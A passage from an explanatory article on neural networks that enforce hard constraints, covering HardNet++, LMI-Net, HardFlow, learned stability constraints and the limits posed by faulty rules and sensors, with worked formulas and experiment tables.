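The rheology study uses only the one-inequality formula and *ShardNet* builds on HardNet-Cvx, so they don't test the HardNet-Aff formula for several constraints either. Min and Azizan have published their code, so other researchers could repeat the three tests.

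### HardNet++: nonlinear constraints

HardNet++, which Goertzen and colleagues introduced in April 2026, handles constraints that are not affine. For example, a robot's change in position depends on its speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading. If a network outputs a whole planned path, with both the control inputs and the resulting positions, these equations of motion become nonlinear equality constraints.

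The method treats each constraint as affine near the current output, much as a short piece of a curve looks straight. It makes a correction based on that approximation, recalculates the approximation at the new output and repeats. For constraints b_l ≤ c(y) ≤ b_u, each step is

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

The list r contains the violations, which are positive where a value exceeds its upper bound and negative where it falls below its lower bound. The matrix J contains the slopes of the constraints at the current y. If the constraints are affine and ε is zero, this is the HardNet-Aff formula, and one step is enough. A positive ε damps the correction by shortening the step, especially where the slopes are shallow.

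Without damping, the steps can overshoot and make no progress. For the constraint y/√(1 + y²) = 0, which only y = 0 satisfies, the undamped formula replaces y with −y³, so an output that starts at 1 alternates between −1 and 1 forever. With ε = 0.6, the output goes from 1 to about 0.66, then 0.31, then 0.12. Damping also means the rows of J don't have to be independent, because JJᵀ + εI always has an inverse when ε is positive. HardNet++ can therefore handle more constraints than outputs.

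Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violations shrink towards zero under certain conditions. Let V be half the sum of the squared violations. The theorem assumes that the slopes of the constraints are bounded, that the gradient of V changes at a rate of at most L, and that ε is greater than L/2. It also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which here means that the squared length of V's gradient is at least 2μV for some positive constant μ. This prevents the procedure from getting stuck, because V can't be flat anywhere except where the violations are zero. If a feasible output exists, then after k steps

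V(y_k) ≤ (1 − 2μc)ᵏ V(y₀)

where c is a positive number that depends on ε, L and the bound on the slopes.

So HardNet++ guarantees convergence to any chosen tolerance, whereas HardNet-Aff satisfies its constraints exactly after one step. If the factor in brackets were 0.9, V would fall to a millionth of its starting value in 132 steps. But the designer usually doesn't know μ, so can't calculate how many steps are enough. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition can also fail in ordinary problems. For example, if a planned position is exactly at the centre of an elliptical obstacle, the violation is at its largest but the slope of the constraint is zero, so that constraint gives no direction for moving the position out.

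### The predictive-control test

Goertzen and colleagues tested HardNet++ on model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their robot, a simpler unicycle controlled by its forward and turning speeds, had to reach a target while avoiding one elliptical obstacle. The network outputs a ten-step plan with 50 variables. Each plan must satisfy 30 equalities for the equations of motion and 50 inequalities for the speed limits and the obstacle. HardNet++ made 500 corrections to each plan.

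The table gives the results for 100 random starting positions. Extra cost is measured relative to the plan found by IPOPT.

| Measure | HardNet++ | DC3 | Soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average extra cost | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Largest extra cost | 18% | 122% | 123% |
| Largest error in the equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Largest speed-limit violation | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest obstacle violation | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

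HardNet++ produced plans with much lower objective values than DC3, and its worst violations of the inequalities were smaller. But DC3 satisfied the equations of motion exactly, because it computes some outputs from the others. That is easy in this problem, where the starting position and the speeds determine every later position. In HardNet++'s worst case, a planned position or heading differed by 0.058 from the value that the equations of motion give for the planned speeds. The planned positions can therefore avoid the obstacle while the planned speeds take the robot somewhere slightly different. Replanning after each step limits how far these errors build up, and in the one full run that Goertzen and colleagues plotted, the robot avoided the obstacle and stayed close to the optimal path.

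### LMI-Net: matrix inequalities

Control engineers often prove that a system is stable by finding a matrix that satisfies a linear matrix inequality, which requires a weighted sum of given matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) enforces these inequalities with a layer that alternates between enforcing an affine constraint and setting negative eigenvalues to zero. Like HardNet++, the layer is guaranteed only to converge. When the network designed controllers for systems unlike those in its training data, 14.6% of its outputs violated the inequality after 500 iterations and 3.4% after 4,000, compared with 79.2% for a soft penalty.

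## Building guarantees in or adding them afterward

HardNet's guarantee comes from the formula in its last layer, so it holds however the network was trained. An engineer could attach the layer to an ordinary network after training, and the outputs would still satisfy the constraints. But Azizan and his co-authors argue for training the network with the layer in place.

Azizan and Min begin their case for building guarantees in with the weaknesses of the alternatives. Penalizing violations during training doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy its constraints. Verification, which checks a finished network mathematically, is hard to scale and doesn't repair a network that fails. A safety filter, which overrides a finished network's unsafe outputs, prevents violations, but the network isn't trained to account for it. A network trained with the correction in place can learn to produce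 good corrected outputs.

### Penalties, verifiers and filters

Guarantees matter most where failures must be extremely rare. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, the chair of a study committee says that 95 or 97 percent performance may satisfy machine learning researchers, but safety-critical systems need an error rate of 10⁻⁹. Testing can hardly establish such a rate, because it would take about three billion independent trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a billion.

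Penalties can allow unlimited violations. Grontas and colleagues, who work independently of Azizan's group, point out that some problems have no solution once a penalty replaces the constraint. For example, if the task is to maximize y subject to y ≤ 1, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of violation, each unit above 1 adds 1 to the objective and the penalty subtracts only 0.5, so training pushes y up without limit.

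Min and Azizan divide verifiers into two groups. Constraint-based verifiers often give exact answers but have not scaled to practical networks. Abstraction-based verifiers calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output, but the range may be too wide to be useful. For example, suppose two units in a network always have the same value, between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference, which is always 0. A verifier that tracks each unit's range separately can show only that the output lies between −1 and 1, so it can't certify that the output stays below 0.5.

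Searching for failures can help repair a network, although the repair takes more training. MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* describes 2024 work in which researchers generated counterexamples that took little computation to find, such as misleading sensor data, and optimized a robot's controller to cope with them. They then used a scalable verifier, α,β-CROWN, to prove worst-case guarantees. Verifiers can also check properties that HardNet's formula can't impose, such as whether a small change in the input ever causes a large change in the output.

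CBF-QP is one kind of safety filter. Another, called shielding, replaces an unsafe decision with one from a backup policy. Min and Azizan object that shielding "introduces a hard separation between learning and enforcement", which often reduces performance. Training usually can't pass gradients through a shield, so the network can't adapt to it. But the separation also lets engineers inspect the filter on its own, attach it to any controller and change its rules without retraining.

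### Does training through the correction help?

Goertzen and colleagues warn that an output may be "pushed away suboptimally" if the correction is applied only after training. For example, suppose the rule is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 and the loss is (y₁ − 2)² + 9(y₂ − 2)², so errors in y₂ count nine times as much. Ordinary training leads to (2, 2), which has zero loss but violates the rule. HardNet's formula then moves the output to (1, 1), where the loss is 10. The best permitted output is (0.2, 1.8), where the loss is 3.6. Training with the correction in place can find this output, because the gradient is computed from the loss at the corrected output.

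The benefit depends on the loss, though. If both errors count equally, (1, 1) is the best permitted output, and adding the correction after training works just as well. Training through the correction should therefore help most in learned optimization and control, where the nearest permitted output is often not the best one.

Min and Azizan's experiments don't isolate this benefit, because none of them adds the correction to a plain network after training. The closest comparison is with CBF-QP, whose cost was nearly twice HardNet's. But CBF-QP involves no learning, so the difference combines the effect of learning with the effect of training through the correction. Min and Azizan could separate these effects by attaching the enforcement layer to their trained plain network and measuring the resulting cost.

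Grontas and colleagues compared training through Πnet's orthogonal projection with adding the projection after training, and their results favoured training through it. The benefit could be larger for HardNet, because training through its parallel projection can discourage the long moves that this projection sometimes makes. Adding the correction afterward, however, avoids the risk of vanishing gradients.

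### Learning the constraint with the model

Sometimes the designer knows what kind of constraint should hold but not the exact constraint. For example, an engineer may know that a machine should settle down after a disturbance without knowing the equations that govern it. Azizan writes in his 2025 MIT talk abstract that HardNet also works for constraints that "must be learned from data in a parametric form", and he gives stable control and chaotic systems as applications.

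The stability constraint uses a Lyapunov function, V(x), which is zero at the system's resting state and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling towards zero, the system settles, much as a ball with friction settles at the bottom of a bowl. Suppose a network predicts y, the rate at which the state x changes. The constraint is

∇V(x)·y ≤ −αV(x)

where ∇V(x) lists the slopes of V and α is a positive constant. At any given state this is one affine inequality on y, so the one-inequality formula can enforce it. V can itself be a neural network, and training can adjust it together with the prediction. The designer chooses the form of the rule, and the data determine the coefficients.

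Min, Richards and Azizan used this idea for control in 2023. Their method, CoILS, is for systems whose equations are unknown. It learns a model of the system together with a controller, and enforces the stability constraint on the model.

The formula corrects the model's predictions, so its guarantee covers the learned model but not necessarily the real system. If the real rate of change differs from the prediction by e, the rate of change of V differs by ∇V·e. V is still certain to fall if |∇V||e| is less than αV. With V = x² and α = 1, the error must be below 0.5 at x = 1 and below 0.05 at x = 0.1. The model therefore has to be more accurate near the resting state, or the real system might stop settling before it gets there.

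*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) uses HardNet to learn an observer, which estimates a system's state from its measurements. HardNet restricts the search to stable models, so the only condition left to verify afterward is that ∇V is not zero. That check is still needed because the formula divides by |∇V|².

A chaotic system needs a different rule, because it never settles. The weather, for example, keeps changing, but temperatures and wind speeds stay within limits. A learned model can match short stretches of data and still produce values that grow without limit in a long simulation. "Chaos does not mean anything can happen," Azizan told Chandler in an interview for *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems* (2026), which describes a method that Tang, Sapsis and Azizan published in *PNAS* that year.

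Their method learns a boundary and requires the model's energy to fall outside it. One way to write such a rule is

∇E(x)·y ≤ −α(E(x) − c)

where E is a learned energy function and c is its value on the boundary. Outside the boundary, the right-hand side is negative, so the energy must fall. Inside, the energy can rise, but it can't pass c. The model can therefore behave chaotically inside the boundary, and a path that starts outside approaches it instead of running away. (The region inside must itself be bounded.)

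The researchers' model reproduced the butterfly-shaped pattern of the Lorenz 63 system, a standard three-variable example of chaos. Simulated paths that started outside the learned boundary lost energy, as the rule requires. The guarantee covers the model, so it rules out runaway simulations but doesn't make a forecast for a particular day accurate. The learned boundary could also be wrong if the data contain no examples of rare extremes.

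### HardFlow: constraints for pretrained models

Many organizations use large pretrained models that they can't afford to rebuild around an enforcement layer. *HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) enforces constraints on such models without changing their parameters. *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* published the paper in September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *New method enables AI for safety-critical situations*).

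HardFlow works with flow-matching models, which gradually turn random noise into a sample, such as an image or a planned route. Time t runs from 0, when the sample x is pure noise, to 1, when it is finished. At each step the network outputs a velocity v, and the sample moves a short distance in that direction. Earlier methods often projected the sample onto the feasible set after every step. Li and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because only the finished sample has to satisfy the constraints.

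HardFlow instead applies the constraints to a prediction of the finished sample. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, each controlled step works as follows:

1. Take the model's usual step to a new x, and compute the velocity v there.
2. Predict the finished sample, z = x + (1 − t)v.
3. Find a sample z* that satisfies the constraints, stays close to z and has a low cost, such as a short distance to a target.
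4. Replace x with tz* + (1 − t)n, where n = x − tv is the model's estimate of the original noise.

Suppose the sample is a single number that must not exceed 3.5. At t = 0.8, with x = 3 and v = 5, the predicted finished sample is 4. If there is no cost, z* is 3.5. The noise estimate is −1, so the new x is 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, and generation continues from there. At t = 1 the noise term disappears and the finished sample is exactly z*, so it satisfies the constraints even if the earlier predictions were poor.

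This proof assumes that a feasible sample exists and that the solver finds one at the last step. An ordinary solver may not find one if the constraints are nonconvex. HardFlow's guarantee is therefore weaker in practice than that of HardNet-Aff, which needs no solver.

Li and colleagues tested HardFlow on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting six pillars or several new obstacles. The new obstacles blocked many of the routes in the training data. The table gives results for 50 trials, with the number of steps averaged over those without a collision.

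| Method | Trials without a collision | Steps to target | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model alone | 6% | 58.7 | 0.06 s |
| Choose the best feasible plan from 64 | 50% | 63.2 | 0.06 s |
| Optimize only the finished plan | 4% | 57.5 | 0.05 s |
| Project after every step | 46% | 67.2 | 0.35 s |
| Project in the second half only | 76% | 67 | 0.24 s |
| HardFlow | 100% | 52.5 | 0.19 s |

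The method with the 4% result corrected only the finished output, but it also lacked a term to keep the plan close to the model's original one, which apparently mattered more. When Li and colleagues removed this term from HardFlow, its success rate fell to 10%. The plans satisfied the constraints but were physically unrealistic, so the robot couldn't carry them out reliably. Timing matters too, but HardFlow still avoided collisions in 84% of trials when it intervened only in the last 20% of the steps.

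In a maze test, HardFlow avoided the obstacles in all 50 trials. So did SafeFlowMatcher, a competing method, but it took 7.6 seconds per plan, compared with 4.1 for HardFlow and 0.08 for the pretrained model alone. The other methods avoided the obstacles in at most 88% of trials. Even 50 successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. In a test on controlling a fluid-like system, HardFlow used the least control energy of the five methods that had no violations.

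Azizan also helped design HardFlow, a method that adds guarantees after training, which qualifies the case for building them in. Li and colleagues note that retraining a model to satisfy constraints can take much more computation and may be unstable. Their results support the narrower claim that a correction works better when it can influence how the model produces its output. Li and colleagues also suggest moving some of HardFlow's run-time work into training. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) similarly includes a projection in the training of a flow-matching model. The projection is only approximate because gradients pass through a fixed number of solver steps.

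### Wrong rules and faulty sensors

Many safety requirements are hard to write as inequalities on an output. For example, no obvious weighted sum shows whether a chatbot's answer is misleading. Designers can constrain a measurable substitute, but an output can satisfy the substitute without meeting the real requirement.

Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they edited photographs of faces. To preserve each person's identity, they limited a score of how different the edited image looks from the original. HardFlow met the limit in every edit. A competing method met it in 94% of edits but often produced visibly degraded images. Li and colleagues also warn that an optimizer "may exploit loopholes in the cost and constraint specification", so HardFlow stays close to the pretrained model's output. This helps only if the pretrained model already behaves well in the respects the constraints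 don't cover.

Even a correct rule fails if its inputs are wrong. If the car driving towards a wall is 2 metres away but a faulty sensor reports 10, the enforcement layer allows speeds of up to 10 metres per second instead of 2. The layer doesn't correct these speeds because they satisfy the constraint computed from the faulty reading.

In the abstract of a talk at the University of California San Diego, Azizan combines hard constraints with run-time monitors and adaptation methods, and doesn't present the constraints as sufficient on their own. The monitors estimate a model's uncertainty and detect inputs unlike its training data. The adaptation methods update a model quickly from small amounts of new data when conditions change. *ATOM-CBF*, one of the related papers he lists, is about safe control with unfamiliar sensor measurements.

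In the car example, a monitor could flag the strange reading so the car slows down. Adaptation could help if worn brakes made the car respond differently from its model. But neither gives the kind of guarantee that HardNet's formula does. Azizan writes that monitors "mitigate risks", and they can miss a faulty reading that looks normal.
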